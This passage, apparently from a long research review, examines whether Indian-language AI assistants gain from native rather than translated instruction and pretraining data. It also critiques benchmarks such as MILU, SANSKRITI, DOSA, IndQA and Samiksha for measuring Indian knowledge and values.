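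The full Updesh model did better than either part alone. This ranking supports mixing grounded and translated data, but it doesn't establish that grounding is essential.

### What Wikipedia leaves out

Chitale and colleagues warn that Wikipedia may favour well-documented urban practices over those of rural people and minorities. Wikipedia's rules contribute to this by requiring editors to cite published sources, so a temple that historians have written about gets an article more easily than a song that women in one district sing while transplanting rice. A better model can't make up for this, because questions limited to an article's content can't include a custom the article omits.

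An encyclopedia also has articles on festivals, dynasties, dishes and dances, but few on everyday etiquette, such as what to take to a neighbour's house after a death, how to refuse a second helping without offending the host, or how a tenant should address a landlord. People ask assistants about such things, and Indian answers would often differ from American ones.

Grounded questions also tend to name their subject. An article on *poha* is likely to yield a question about how people in Maharashtra prepare it, but less likely to yield a plain request for breakfast ideas. Most cultural items in Updesh therefore probably resemble Krutrim's IC-3 examples and share their weakness.

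A page in an Indian language may itself be a translation. Around 2010, Google paid translators to put English articles into Tamil, Telugu and several other Indian languages, and Wikipedia now offers its editors a translation tool. If Qwen wrote a question from a translated Tamil page, the example would count as grounded in Tamil text even though its content came from English.

Developers could use other sources, such as the school textbooks, parliamentary debates, radio bulletins and old books that AI4Bharat had already gathered for training base models. These would add subjects that Wikipedia covers poorly, but textbooks and official broadcasts have their own biases, and no collection of documents includes much of what people know only from living in a place.

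### The judgments of the teacher model

Qwen served as the teacher for Updesh, meaning that it wrote training examples for other models. It influences the data most where the source article leaves open what to write. Qwen has little room to add an opinion when it restates the date of a festival from an article, and more when it writes a story, a conversation or an explanation of causes.

A Wikipedia article about the joint family, in which several generations share a home, might report that such households have become less common in cities. If asked about the consequences, Qwen could emphasize the loneliness of grandparents or the freedom of young wives. Both answers would be faithful to the article, and many Indians would agree with each. Choosing which to emphasize is a value judgment that neither the Wikipedia editors nor the developers made.

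A single model, Qwen, wrote all 2.15 million grounded examples in Updesh, across 14 languages, so any patterns in Qwen's output could recur in Hindi, Odia and Tamil. Experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, in which model-written examples shifted a model's stance on immigration, give some reason to worry about this.

These habits are not necessarily Chinese. Alibaba trained Qwen on text in many languages, including a great deal of English, so the views it expresses on family life may be closer to those of American models than to those of people in Chengdu. The company's location could matter more on some other subjects. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and it claims most of the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh. The "Culture of India" categories would turn up subjects like the state's best-known monastery, at Tawang. Even with an article on the monastery's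 history to work from, Qwen might avoid or soften a question about the border.

The team did not test whether Qwen's values entered the answers. The raters checked reasoning answers for stereotypes and cultural insensitivity, which would catch an insult but probably not a mild preference spread over thousands of examples. To look for such a preference, researchers could have Qwen and a model from another country answer the same questions from the same articles, then ask Indian readers where the two differ in judgment.

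## Other experiments comparing translated and native training data

Microsoft's comparison of the two parts of Updesh couldn't isolate the effect of Indian source texts. Other researchers have compared native and translated data more directly, but mostly in other languages or in the earlier training of the base model.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair test would train copies of one base model, each on the same number of examples. The datasets should cover the same tasks, which they did not in Microsoft's comparison. Their answers should also match in length, because models imitate the length of the answers they are trained on, and length can affect an LLM judge's scores.

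Quality is harder to equalise. If one group of writers is more careful than the other, the experiment measures that difference in care. But researchers can't make all the answers equally good for Indian users, because the experiment is meant to test whether Indian writers serve those users better. They can only give both groups the same pay, time and instructions.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary who writes the requests and who writes the answers. Suppose Americans write 1,000 requests and Hindi speakers in India write another 1,000 for the same list of tasks. An American and an Indian each answer every request. The team then trains one copy of the model on each combination. Let a be the score with American requests and American answers, b with American requests and Indian answers, c with Indian requests and American answers, and d with both from Indians. Then

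effect of Indian answers = ½[(b − a) + (d − c)]

effect of Indian requests = ½[(c − a) + (d − b)]

If d − c is much larger than b − a, Indian answers help mainly when the requests are Indian too. A developer who replaced only the answers in a translated set would then gain little.

The American text would have to be machine-translated into Hindi, and translation errors would put it at a disadvantage. The team could offset this by machine-translating the Indian text into English and back into Hindi. A fifth copy of the model, trained on the original Hindi, would show how much harm the translation does.

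Indian users would rate answers to new requests without knowing which model wrote each answer. Some of these requests, like the breakfast question, would not mention India. Survey questions would measure values, and arithmetic questions would serve as a check, since the writer's country should hardly matter for them. The team would also need to repeat each training run a few times to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

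### Native and translated examples in Spanish, Russian and Chinese

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, ran a simpler version of this experiment. For native data, they used examples that Aya volunteers had written in Spanish (3,854), Russian (423) and Chinese (3,944). For comparison, they translated equal numbers of the volunteers' English examples, once with Google Translate and once with Command R, a language model from Cohere. They trained eight base models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one language at a time.

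This design keeps the base model and the number of examples equal, but doesn't control for task, length or the care that volunteers took. The Aya volunteer who split passages in two instead of writing requests did some of that work in English, so the translated sets may include some of those examples.

The scores below are averages for the four largest models. The translated column averages the results for the two translators.

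| Test | Native data | Translated data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU: exam questions from Chinese sources | 58.0 | 55.5 | 2.5 |
| TyDi QA: Russian speakers' questions about articles | 33.3 | 30.7 | 2.6 |
| XQuAD: finding answers in passages translated from English | 29.8 | 21.6 | 8.2 |
| MGSM: translated school arithmetic | 33.9 | 33.5 | 0.4 |
| MMLU: machine-translated exam questions | 49.2 | 48.3 | 0.9 |
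| Open-ended questions translated from English (50 to 250 points) | 194.9 | 140.2 | 54.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that native data helps on tests that originate in the language itself and on tests where the model must write text. MGSM is an exception to the second claim, since the model writes out its reasoning but the gap between native and translated data is tiny, which supports the case for translation. In Russian, the choice of translator mattered more than whether the data was native. Models trained on Command R's translations averaged 32.6 on TyDi QA, close to the native score, while those trained on Google's averaged 28.9.

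Culture probably does not explain the gap on XQuAD, because the passages come from English and contain the answers. Chen and colleagues translated requests and answers separately, so a phrase that appeared in both the English request and its answer might have been translated into Chinese in two different ways. A model trained on such pairs could learn to paraphrase wording that it should copy from the request.

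Native data's large advantage on open-ended questions is also puzzling. It appeared on 50 questions translated from English, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, but not on 50 questions originally asked in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. If native examples had helped by supplying local knowledge, the advantage should have been greatest on the second set. With a different judge, the advantage on the translated questions was slight and appeared only for larger models.

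The team translated the Russian and Chinese native examples into English and back to separate the effect of the examples' origin from the damage done by translation. On CMMLU, models trained on these back-translated examples beat those trained on translated English ones in all ten comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. The four largest models averaged 56.9 with the back-translated data, 58.0 with the original native data, and 55.5 with the translated English data. A little over half of the gap between native and translated English data therefore came from the examples' origin, which includes their tasks and quality as well as the knowledge of China they contain. The Russian results were mixed.

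The models probably learned little about China from the native examples. Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, to a hundredth of its usual value. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored about 72 on CMMLU with any of the three datasets. At the usual rate, it scored 72.3 with native data and about 68 with translated data. The translated examples seem to have disrupted the model's existing knowledge, while the native ones seem to have added almost nothing. The team presents the lower rate as a way to close the gap, but with steps that small, the model may have learned little from either kind of data.

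They also report that on tests requiring written answers, the gap grows as the native-trained model's score rises. Part of this is built into the calculation. If N is the native score and T the translated one,

Cov(N − T, N) = Var(N) − Cov(N, T)

A native score that is high by chance raises both N and the gap, so the two would tend to rise together even if the data made no difference.

Later researchers have tried methods between plain translation and native writing. *The Art of Asking* (2025) rewrites translated requests to make them more natural and more difficult, and reports much better results than with plain translations. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) localises English instruction data for European languages while trying to keep each task valid.

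### A Hindi-English model with Indian data

In *Improving Multilingual Capabilities with Cultural and Local Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025), Kadiyala, Pullakhandam and colleagues trained two models on 485,000 English and Hindi examples. About a fifth of the examples concerned Indian subjects. GPT-4o mini wrote these from published collections on Indian law, taxes, the civil service exam, medicines, cooking and travel, and annotators checked them. The rest covered general tasks such as mathematics, reasoning and summarising, and most of the Hindi in that part was translated.

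The average score on five Hindi tests rose from 75.5 to 78.4 for Phi-4 and from 71.3 to 74.3 for Qwen 2.5. The paper reports Qwen 2.5's final average as 74.8, but the five individual scores it lists average 74.3.

Kadiyala and colleagues never removed the local knowledge on its own, so their experiments do not show how much it contributed, despite the paper's title. In more than 140 trial runs on seven models, they varied the share of Hindi from 10 to 100 percent and compared training with and without "domain data", meaning examples from the domains that the tests cover. Raising the share of Hindi from 10 to 100 percent lifted Qwen's Hindi average from 73.0 to 75.6 with domain data and from 72.8 to 74.4 without it.

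The tests were also poorly suited to detecting local knowledge. They included Hindi versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, and of MMLU, whose law questions are mostly about American law. Learning Indian tax rules would do little to raise a model's score on them. In another 2,097 comparisons, annotators judged the model's Hindi answers against those of other developers' models, but not against those of a version trained without the Indian data.

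The team reports that a version of Qwen trained "purely on translated data" did almost as well, and concludes that the method should work for languages with little native data. They made that data by translating their own dataset into English and back into Hindi, so it still contained the Indian legal and tax questions. The run therefore shows that translation lowered scores on the Hindi tests by about 0.4 points, but it can't serve as the missing control for the effect of the Indian content.

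### Is pretraining the real bottleneck?

Some researchers argue that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and that instruction tuning mainly teaches it the form of a good reply. Chen and colleagues discuss this idea as the "superficial alignment hypothesis". If it is right, a few thousand Indian examples can't make up for the severe shortage of Indian text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) reports over 14 trillion words in one open English collection and 11 billion Hindi words in its multilingual counterpart.

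In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on either native or translated text in Tamil and Indonesian, then trained some of the translated-text models further on native text. These are the results for their largest models, which have 774 million parameters.

| Test | Native text only | Translated text only | Translated, then native |
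|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil grammar | 70.9 | 62.8 | 72.8 |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2 | 90.6 | 92.1 |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

In Tamil, the model trained on both translated and native text did best, even though it used half as much native text as the native-only model and the translation software was poor. The sentiment scores may slightly overstate the benefit of translated data, because every model learned that task from translated English reviews.

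Toxicity was the exception, which Velasco and Roque attribute to cultural nuance. A simpler possible explanation is that half of their English text came from educational web pages, which contain few insults in any language. They didn't run the toxicity test in Tamil.

At Krutrim, Manoj and colleagues studied how to generate better pretraining text in Indian languages. About 70 percent of their BhashaKritika corpus is text that models wrote from English web documents, some of which the team selected for their Indian subjects. In one experiment, they gave models documents available in both English and Indian languages, and measured how much of the output their quality filters rejected. The filters rejected an average of 5.8 percent across eight languages when both the document and the instructions were in English. The average fell to 4.8 percent with an Indian-language document and English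 instructions, and rose to 6.6 percent when both were in the Indian language. Gujarati accounts for more than half of that rise.

The team also prompted models with personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. The filters rejected 1.5 percent of the text generated from Indian-language personas and 1.9 percent of the text from English ones. Adding a randomly chosen document to an English persona raised the rejection rate to 14.4 percent. The filters check for faults such as the wrong language, repetition and unlikely wording. They would pass a fluent Hindi essay on choosing an American college, so a low rejection rate is not evidence that the text suits India.

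Manoj and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with either web text or BhashaKritika as its Indian-language data. On MILU, a test built from Indian exam questions, the model scored 28.3 percent with web text and 28.2 percent with BhashaKritika. Both scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so results from a model this small can't show whether models learn more about India from web text or BhashaKritika.

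The corpus also contains Indian prejudices. The team measured whether words for Hindus appeared near more favourable words than words for Muslims did. The difference fell from 1.43 standard deviations in the source web documents to 1.14 in the textbook-style Hindi text generated from them, so much of the bias remained.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat built Nemotron-Pretraining-Indic, a corpus of about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, entirely by translating English text. They told the translating models to preserve facts and references to people, places and organisations, so the translations keep the American content of the originals.

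Before adding this corpus, the team tested older ones by continuing to pretrain an NVIDIA model on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. The model scored 47.1 on MILU before this training. Native web text raised its score to 62.0, text translated from English Wikipedia and its sister sites to 60.8, and a mixture of native and translated text to 63.3. Translated text alone produced over 90 percent of the gain from native web text. However, English Wikipedia has many articles on India, and the team ran each version only once.

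Combining the new corpus with native web text improved on the best public mixture by 1.3 points on MILU and 8.0 points on translated school arithmetic. Defenders of translation would predict roughly this result, since they expect translated data to help most on tasks that depend little on culture. Translation also seems to help with Indian exam questions in languages with less native text. In Punjabi, adding translated text raised the MILU score from 59.1 to 65.8.

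These results support translation as a way to build general ability and some knowledge of India. They don't show whether translated data also imports Western norms, because none of the four Indian-language tests in these comparisons measured manners, values or what a model recommends when a user doesn't mention India.

### Training on surveys and social norms

A few teams have trained models on evidence of people's values and then tested them. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) used data from 12 countries in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Each model had to predict a respondent's answers from a short description that included age, country, religion and general outlook. It was trained on 15 questions and tested on six others. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, from 49.7 to 57.9 percent. Always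 choosing the most common answer to each question would score 52.6 percent.

Ziaei also measured whether the model reproduced the range of opinion within a country, using

σᵣ = standard deviation of predicted answers / standard deviation of people's answers

A value of 1 means the right amount of disagreement. Survey training lowered the value from 0.64 to 0.50. It was between 0.70 and 0.87 for rich Western countries, but only 0.11 for Nigeria, as if nearly all Nigerians agreed. An assistant trained on Indian survey answers could likewise give every user the majority's view of marriage or religion.

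Ordinary instruction tuning had a larger effect. The Llama base model's σᵣ fell from 1.22 to 0.59 after instruction tuning, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Some of the drop may be due to the base model's different prompt format. Even so, the drop and the shifts in opinion that Bhatia and colleagues measured together suggest that instruction tuning changes more than the form of a reply. Pretraining may be the main limit on a model's knowledge of India but not the only source of the values it expresses.

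*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared models from the United States, Poland and China with survey respondents from the same countries. No model matched its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3, did worst on Chinese respondents, although it was by far the smallest of the three. The researchers then trained the Polish model on fewer than 1,200 examples based on the five groups it had represented worst. Its mismatch with people's answers fell by 16.8 percent, but the groups it represented worst were now elderly Chinese people instead of Americans.

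Survey answers may also be too abstract to teach a model how to behave. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate versions of three models for ten cultures, including Bangladesh but not India, and tested whether each version was best at recognising what its own culture finds offensive. A score of 1 means that every version was best on its own culture. Llama scored 0.76 with survey data alone and 0.89 with added descriptions of everyday social norms. The team reports that such material consistently makes the versions more distinct, but only seven of the 15 combinations that included Wikipedia articles or social norms beat survey data alone. Surveys plus social norms was the only combination that did so for all three models, and for two of them the gain was just 0.02.

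*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) trains a model on generated examples based on social norms, then has the model answer World Values Survey questions as 1,000 different respondents per culture. This method would suit an Indian experiment in which researchers train one copy of a model on examples written by Indians and another on translated American examples, then see which copy's answers are closer to those Indians gave.

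## Tests of knowledge about India

Testing whether an assistant knows enough about India requires questions about India, but many of the experiments described so far used translated English exams. Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs*, reviewed 14 papers that tested models in Indian languages. They found that most of the datasets were direct translations from English, which they call "a serious limitation". Since 2024, several teams have built tests from questions that people in India wrote.

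### What a translated test can't detect

One question in MMLU, an American collection of exam questions, is "Which principle was established by the Supreme Court's decision in Marbury v. Madison?" The answer is judicial review, the power of American courts to strike down unconstitutional laws. Answering a perfect Hindi translation of this question requires the ability to read Hindi and some knowledge of American history, but no knowledge of India.

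*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) pairs this question and others from MMLU with questions from Indian exams. Three of the pairs are paraphrased below.

| Written in America (MMLU) | Written in India (MILU) |
|---|---|
| The principle behind Marbury v. Madison | A 2001 decision by the Maharashtra government that greatly affected education |
| The pull of gravity on the Space Shuttle in orbit | The kind of waves that FASTag, India's electronic toll tag, uses |
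| The chance that Joe, who picks fruit at random, eats two kinds in a day | The percentage of a monthly income of 12,000 rupees that Shyam saves |

MILU measures general schooling as well as knowledge of India. For example, the question about Shyam's savings tests arithmetic, and changing his name to Joe and his pay to dollars would not make it easier.

Translated tests are still useful for comparing how well a model does the same task in different languages, if the translation keeps the task intact. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* describes how NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had leading language models translate English tests and check the results. Native speakers then reviewed a fifth of the items that passed and judged 27 percent of those they reviewed invalid. The team corrected the faults the reviewers found, but a similar share of the unreviewed items is presumably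 still faulty. In earlier trials, translations sometimes dropped the word "except" from a science question, which changes the right answer.

### Questions from Indian examinations

MILU has 79,617 multiple-choice questions in ten Indian languages and English. Verma and colleagues at AI4Bharat and IBM Research India collected them from websites that republish past papers from more than 1,500 competitive exams, including those for the national and state civil services. Indian examiners therefore wrote most of the questions. The 41 subjects range from physics to local history, festivals and law.

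Where a language had too few questions on a subject, GPT-4o translated some from the English part of the collection. These are still Indian exam questions, but they are less likely to cover what a state's own examiners ask in its own language. Translations make up less than 1 percent of the questions in Hindi, 78 percent in Malayalam and 83 percent in Punjabi. The high share in Punjabi weakens NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's evidence that translated training text helps with Indian exam questions in that language.

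GPT-4o had the highest score in 2024, at 74.7 percent, while Airavata scored 28.7 percent. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, its score s is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (4s − 1)/3

By this formula, GPT-4o could answer about 66 percent of the questions without guessing, and Airavata about 5 percent. In October 2026 the best of ten open models, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Super, scored 90.1 percent, which corresponds to answering 87 percent without guessing.

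The 2026 scores come from a cleaned version, MILU-1.5. An audit by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat removed about 3,600 questions, most of them incomplete or missing a figure or passage, and repaired about 750 others. Cleaning raised the scores of three models by about 1.5 points, so it explains little of the improvement since 2024.

Leakage could explain more of it. The exam papers and their answers were already on public websites, and Verma and colleagues then published the whole test. A model trained on those pages may remember an answer without having learned anything else about the subject. Indian exam boards set new papers every year, so developers could check for this with papers set after they collected a model's training data. *ParamBench* (2025) faces the same risk because its Hindi questions come from past papers of the exams for university lecturers and senior civil servants.

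### Questions about the culture of each state

*SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers culture more directly, with 21,853 multiple-choice questions on all 28 states and 8 union territories. Forty annotators, about three quarters of them native speakers of an Indian language, wrote the questions from Wikipedia, a newspaper and websites on travel, customs and art. All the questions are in English, so they don't test whether a model can use its knowledge of India in Hindi or Tamil.

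Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise an answer, but an assistant usually has to produce one. For example, one question asks what a *pandal* is in connection with Durga Puja, a Hindu festival. The options are a type of food, a temporary structure for worship, traditional clothing and a sacred text. A model that only vaguely associates the word with worship can pick the right option. The same model might be unable to explain that neighbourhood committees compete to build the most spectacular *pandal*, or to help a committee plan one.

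The questions in the largest of four groups ask which country a custom or object belongs to. Since the whole test is about Indian culture, the answer must nearly always be India, so a model that always chose India would do very well. Qwen2-1.5B, a small Chinese model, got 90 percent of these questions right but only 51 percent of those that asked for the state.

Across the whole test, GPT-4o scored 87 percent and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 86 percent. The two Indian models, Navarasa and OpenHathi, scored only 40 and 32 percent. These scores date from 2025, when both Indian models were already old. The scores may also understate the weaker models' knowledge. SmolLM, a small model, scored 16 percent, well below chance, which suggests that it chose certain options regardless of the question. The same bias could have lowered the Indian models' scores.

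Maji and colleagues found that models generally did well on religion, traditional medicine and "cultural common sense", and worse on costume, food and art. This may be because some topics have more specific questions than others. Widely known facts are enough to answer many questions about religion, but telling one state's sari from another's requires local detail.

### Objects named by community members

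For *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) asked people from 18 states to name things that matter in their own culture, instead of having examiners or annotators choose what to ask about. Survey respondents named 267 foods, clothes, crafts, festivals, places and other items, which the team calls social artifacts. Pairs of people from the same state then played a guessing game based on Taboo. One player offered up to five clues without using a synonym, and the other had two guesses. After playing, participants suggested another 348 items, for a total of 615.

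The team gave models the players' clues and the name of the state. For one item from Tamil Nadu, the clues were that it is found outside the door of a Tamil house and is made from white powder. The answer is a *kolam*, a pattern drawn on the ground. This test is more demanding than multiple choice because the model has to produce the name itself. However, the survey and the game were in English, and Seth and colleagues acknowledge that this limited what people could name.

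GPT-4 did best of the four models tested. Its combined results across the states covered about 57 percent of the survey items but only about 28 percent of the items people added after the game. Participants said that many of the survey items were famous throughout India, and that the game had reminded them of things they normally took for granted. A test limited to well-known dances and dishes would probably overestimate a model's knowledge of everyday life.

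GPT-4 identified 75 percent of the survey items from Kerala and 22 percent of those from Chhattisgarh, but Chhattisgarh had only nine items, so one more correct guess would have added 11 points. The models' mistakes are more informative than these scores. Models confused Teej with Karwa Chauth, another festival on which women fast for their husbands' long lives. Karwa Chauth is a Punjabi custom that Bollywood films made famous, while Teej is celebrated mainly in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan. The confusion shows a bias towards the India of popular films and has little to do with American assumptions.

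The models in this experiment are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current assistants would perform. The method is still useful because a team could repeat it to find items that earlier tests missed.

### Expert questions and rubrics

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that requires longer answers. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. Indian specialists, 261 in all, wrote the questions. They include a chess grandmaster and a Telugu actor with over 750 films. The questions cover ten subjects, including food, law, literature, religion and everyday life.

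For each question, the experts wrote a model answer and a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. A language model checks whether an answer satisfies each point. If point i is worth wᵢ marks, and mᵢ is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

An invented question in this style is how Tamil women's *kolams* change during the month of Margazhi. The rubric might give 5 marks for larger and more elaborate designs, 3 for the pumpkin flowers that some women place on them, and 2 for the connection with worship at dawn. An answer that mentioned only the larger designs and the dawn worship would score 70 percent. The rubric lets the grader rely on the expert's knowledge, but a correct but unusual answer may lose marks if the expert didn't think of it.

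GPT-5 scored below 40 percent on IndQA when OpenAI launched the test in November 2025, according to the website Parameter. OpenAI had tried every question on GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and some on GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models answered badly. The score therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would fail most questions an Indian user might ask.

This method produces a hard test but biases comparisons against the model used to filter the questions. Suppose two equally good models can each answer 600 of 1,000 questions, including 450 that both can answer. If a developer keeps only the 400 questions that the first model fails, the first model scores zero and the second, which can answer 150 of them, scores 37.5 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that its filter may put its models at a disadvantage against those of other companies.

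OpenAI therefore plans to use IndQA mainly to measure progress within a family of models, but the filter distorts that comparison too. It lowers the scores of GPT-4o and the other models used as filters, so any later OpenAI model appears to have improved more than it has. Comparing two models that came after the filter is fairer. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different questions.

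Parameter argued that IndQA's success depends on public access to its data. Publishing the data would let Indian readers check the rubrics, but it would also increase the risk of the data leaking into model training sets.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology describes its own set of 300 rubric-graded questions in *Inspect India Evals* (2026). They cover the constitution, public health, history, agriculture and state government. Each rubric lists four facts that the answer must include. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model from Sarvam AI, scored 60 percent, while four global models scored between 10 and 30 percent. The ministry concludes that models need specific training on Indian material. It also praises Sarvam-M's grasp of "festive moods", although festivals are not one of the five topics.

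Each model answered only five questions. Sarvam-M passed three, and the weakest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, passed none. Two equally good models would differ by that much by chance about one time in six. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scored only 20 percent on the same questions. The ministry's researchers call the results preliminary and recommend at least 50 questions per task.

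### Health questions from Indian users

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) introduces Samiksha, the test whose method the Updesh ranking used. Its questions are about problems that people need help with, because that is what most people ask an assistant about, whereas experts tend to write questions that show off their subject. The researchers interviewed five civil-society groups that work on health in Indian communities and turned their accounts into topics such as pregnancy, chronic illness and care of the elderly. Fifteen paid native speakers wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They adapted another 780 from questions people had sent to the groups' chatbots.

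In one Kannada question, someone with dengue fever has heard that eating papaya leaves helps and asks whether this is true. The question doesn't mention India, but to answer it well, an assistant has to know that the remedy is popular there and explain when the patient needs a hospital. Other questions are about how to get more iron without eating meat, or what to do when older women in the family disagree with the hospital about when to start breastfeeding.

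Samiksha has no model answers because Hamna and colleagues think many of the questions have no single correct answer. Twenty-three native speakers rated answers to the 810 new questions for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose between pairs of answers. They preferred Qwen3-235B to Sarvam-M, and both to Llama-3.1-405B. The raters were not medical experts, so they might have favoured an answer that confidently repeated a popular mistake.

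GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, put Sarvam-M ahead of Qwen3, so researchers who relied on GPT-4o alone would have reported that the Indian model was best. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and people's was about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-4o's ratings therefore accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in people's ratings.

Part of the disagreement may come from the human raters, whose ratings varied much more than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o also gave nearly every answer close to full marks, which leaves little variation to correlate with the human ratings. The correlation was low even for helpfulness, so the problem isn't limited to cultural nuance. But culture probably makes it worse, since Chitale and colleagues also concluded that LLM judges are limited in assessing culturally sensitive text.

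### Indian and global models on the same questions

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat tested ten open models on MILU-1.5 and IndicQuest. The IndicQuest questions are about Indian regions and are available in both English and Indian languages. An LLM judge graded the IndicQuest answers. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | MILU-1.5 | IndicQuest, English | IndicQuest, Indian languages |
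|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | NVIDIA | 120 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 31 | 87.6 | 65.4 | 61.8 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 | 87.2 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 4 | Google | 26 | 85.6 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| **Sarvam** | Sarvam AI, India | 105 | 84.4 | 59.3 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | NVIDIA | 120 | 82.5 | 69.8 | 56.4 |
| **Evon** | Gnani, India | 30 | 80.0 | 54.7 | 45.0 |
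| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 30 | 78.7 | 44.1 | 34.2 |
| **Sarvam** | Sarvam AI, India | 30 | 74.7 | 45.8 | 36.6 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | NVIDIA | 30 | 68.8 | 52.9 | 28.2 |

The Indian models, in bold, have no general advantage on questions about India. Their scores are no longer close to chance, as Airavata's were in 2024, but Google's 31-billion-parameter model beats Sarvam's largest on both tests. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model had the highest score for usefulness on IndiVibe, a test of open-ended chat, but Gemini, a Google model, graded the responses.

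Every model scored 3 to 25 points higher on IndicQuest in English than in Indian languages. Unless the judge was harsher on answers in Indian languages, the models must know some things about India in English that they fail to use in Hindi or Tamil. A model can also do well on translated tests but less well on Indian ones. The smaller Sarvam model was within 3 points of Google's larger model on translated mathematics but 13 points behind it on MILU-1.5.

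Model size explains some of the differences in scores. In 2024, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 26 percent on MILU, while one with 70 billion scored 64 percent. Scores for Gemma 2 ranged from 31 percent for the smallest model to 61 percent for the largest. But the 2026 models with about 30 billion parameters range from 69 to 88 percent, so size can't be the only cause. The models also differ in age, pretraining text and instruction data, and the scores don't show how much each of these contributes.

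The 2024 results allow a more direct check on instruction data, because Verma and colleagues tested some Indian models before and after instruction tuning. OpenHathi scored 29.2 percent on the Hindi questions, and its instruction-tuned version, Airavata, scored 28.7. After tuning, a Kannada model fell from 28.8 to 26.8 percent, a Telugu model from 26.0 to 25.6, and a Marathi model from 26.3 to 22.9. Verma and colleagues suggest that diverse instruction data helped Airavata, but they compared it with Llama 2's chat model, not with OpenHathi.

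These drops don't prove that instruction tuning erased knowledge. Larger global models' scores also dropped, and Verma and colleagues suggest that assistants handle the test's format of five worked examples less well than base models do. The Indian models scored so close to chance that they had little knowledge to lose.

The choice of base model seems to have mattered more. Among the Hindi assistants, one built on Google's Gemma scored 40 percent and one built on Llama 3 scored 32 percent, while Airavata and Gajendra, both derived from Llama 2, scored under 29 percent. This fits the view that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, so the tests give little support to the idea that translated instruction data is the main reason Indian assistants lack facts about India. They don't rule out that native data would have helped, because no two of the models compared differ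 only in whether their instruction data is native or translated.

### What knowledge tests leave out

Most of these tests include Indian context in their questions. SANSKRITI's questions about states begin with "Location: India", the DOSA prompts name the state, and many MILU questions refer to an Indian law, place or government scheme. A plain request for breakfast ideas lacks that context, so a model that can identify *poha* from a list of Maharashtrian dishes could still recommend oatmeal to someone in Pune.

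Seth and colleagues make a similar distinction. They found that models contain knowledge of many Indian artifacts, and they argue that researchers should investigate why it doesn't appear in the text the models generate. Researchers could test this directly by sending ordinary requests for recipes, gifts or wedding plans in several Indian languages and counting how often the answers fit the user's likely circumstances. They would have to allow for variety, since many people in Pune, for example, eat oatmeal. Samiksha comes closest to this approach because its questions resemble real requests, but none of its four rating criteria covers whether the advice suits life in India.

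Knowing a custom also differs from approving of it. An assistant needs to know what a dowry is to refuse to help someone demand one. Indians disagree about other customs. One model might describe Karwa Chauth as a beautiful expression of devotion, and another might criticize it for not expecting husbands to fast for their wives. If both can name the festival from its clues, they get the same score on DOSA.

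## Tests of whether Indic models share Indian values and manners

Researchers test whether a model shares Indian values by comparing its opinions with Indians' survey answers. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal et al., current version January 2026) is the fullest such study of Indian models. It tested six Indic and six global models on values, cultural knowledge and etiquette, and included a writing study with 115 Indians. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the Indic models align no better with Indian norms than the global ones do, and attribute this to a shortage of data rooted in Indian culture.

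The Indic models were Airavata, Gajendra, Aryabhatta, Nanda, Krutrim-2 and Sarvam-M, which have between 7 and 24 billion parameters. The global models were GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 3.1, Llama 2, Gemma and Aya Expanse. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they do not include Sarvam AI's larger models.

### Placing models on a map of values

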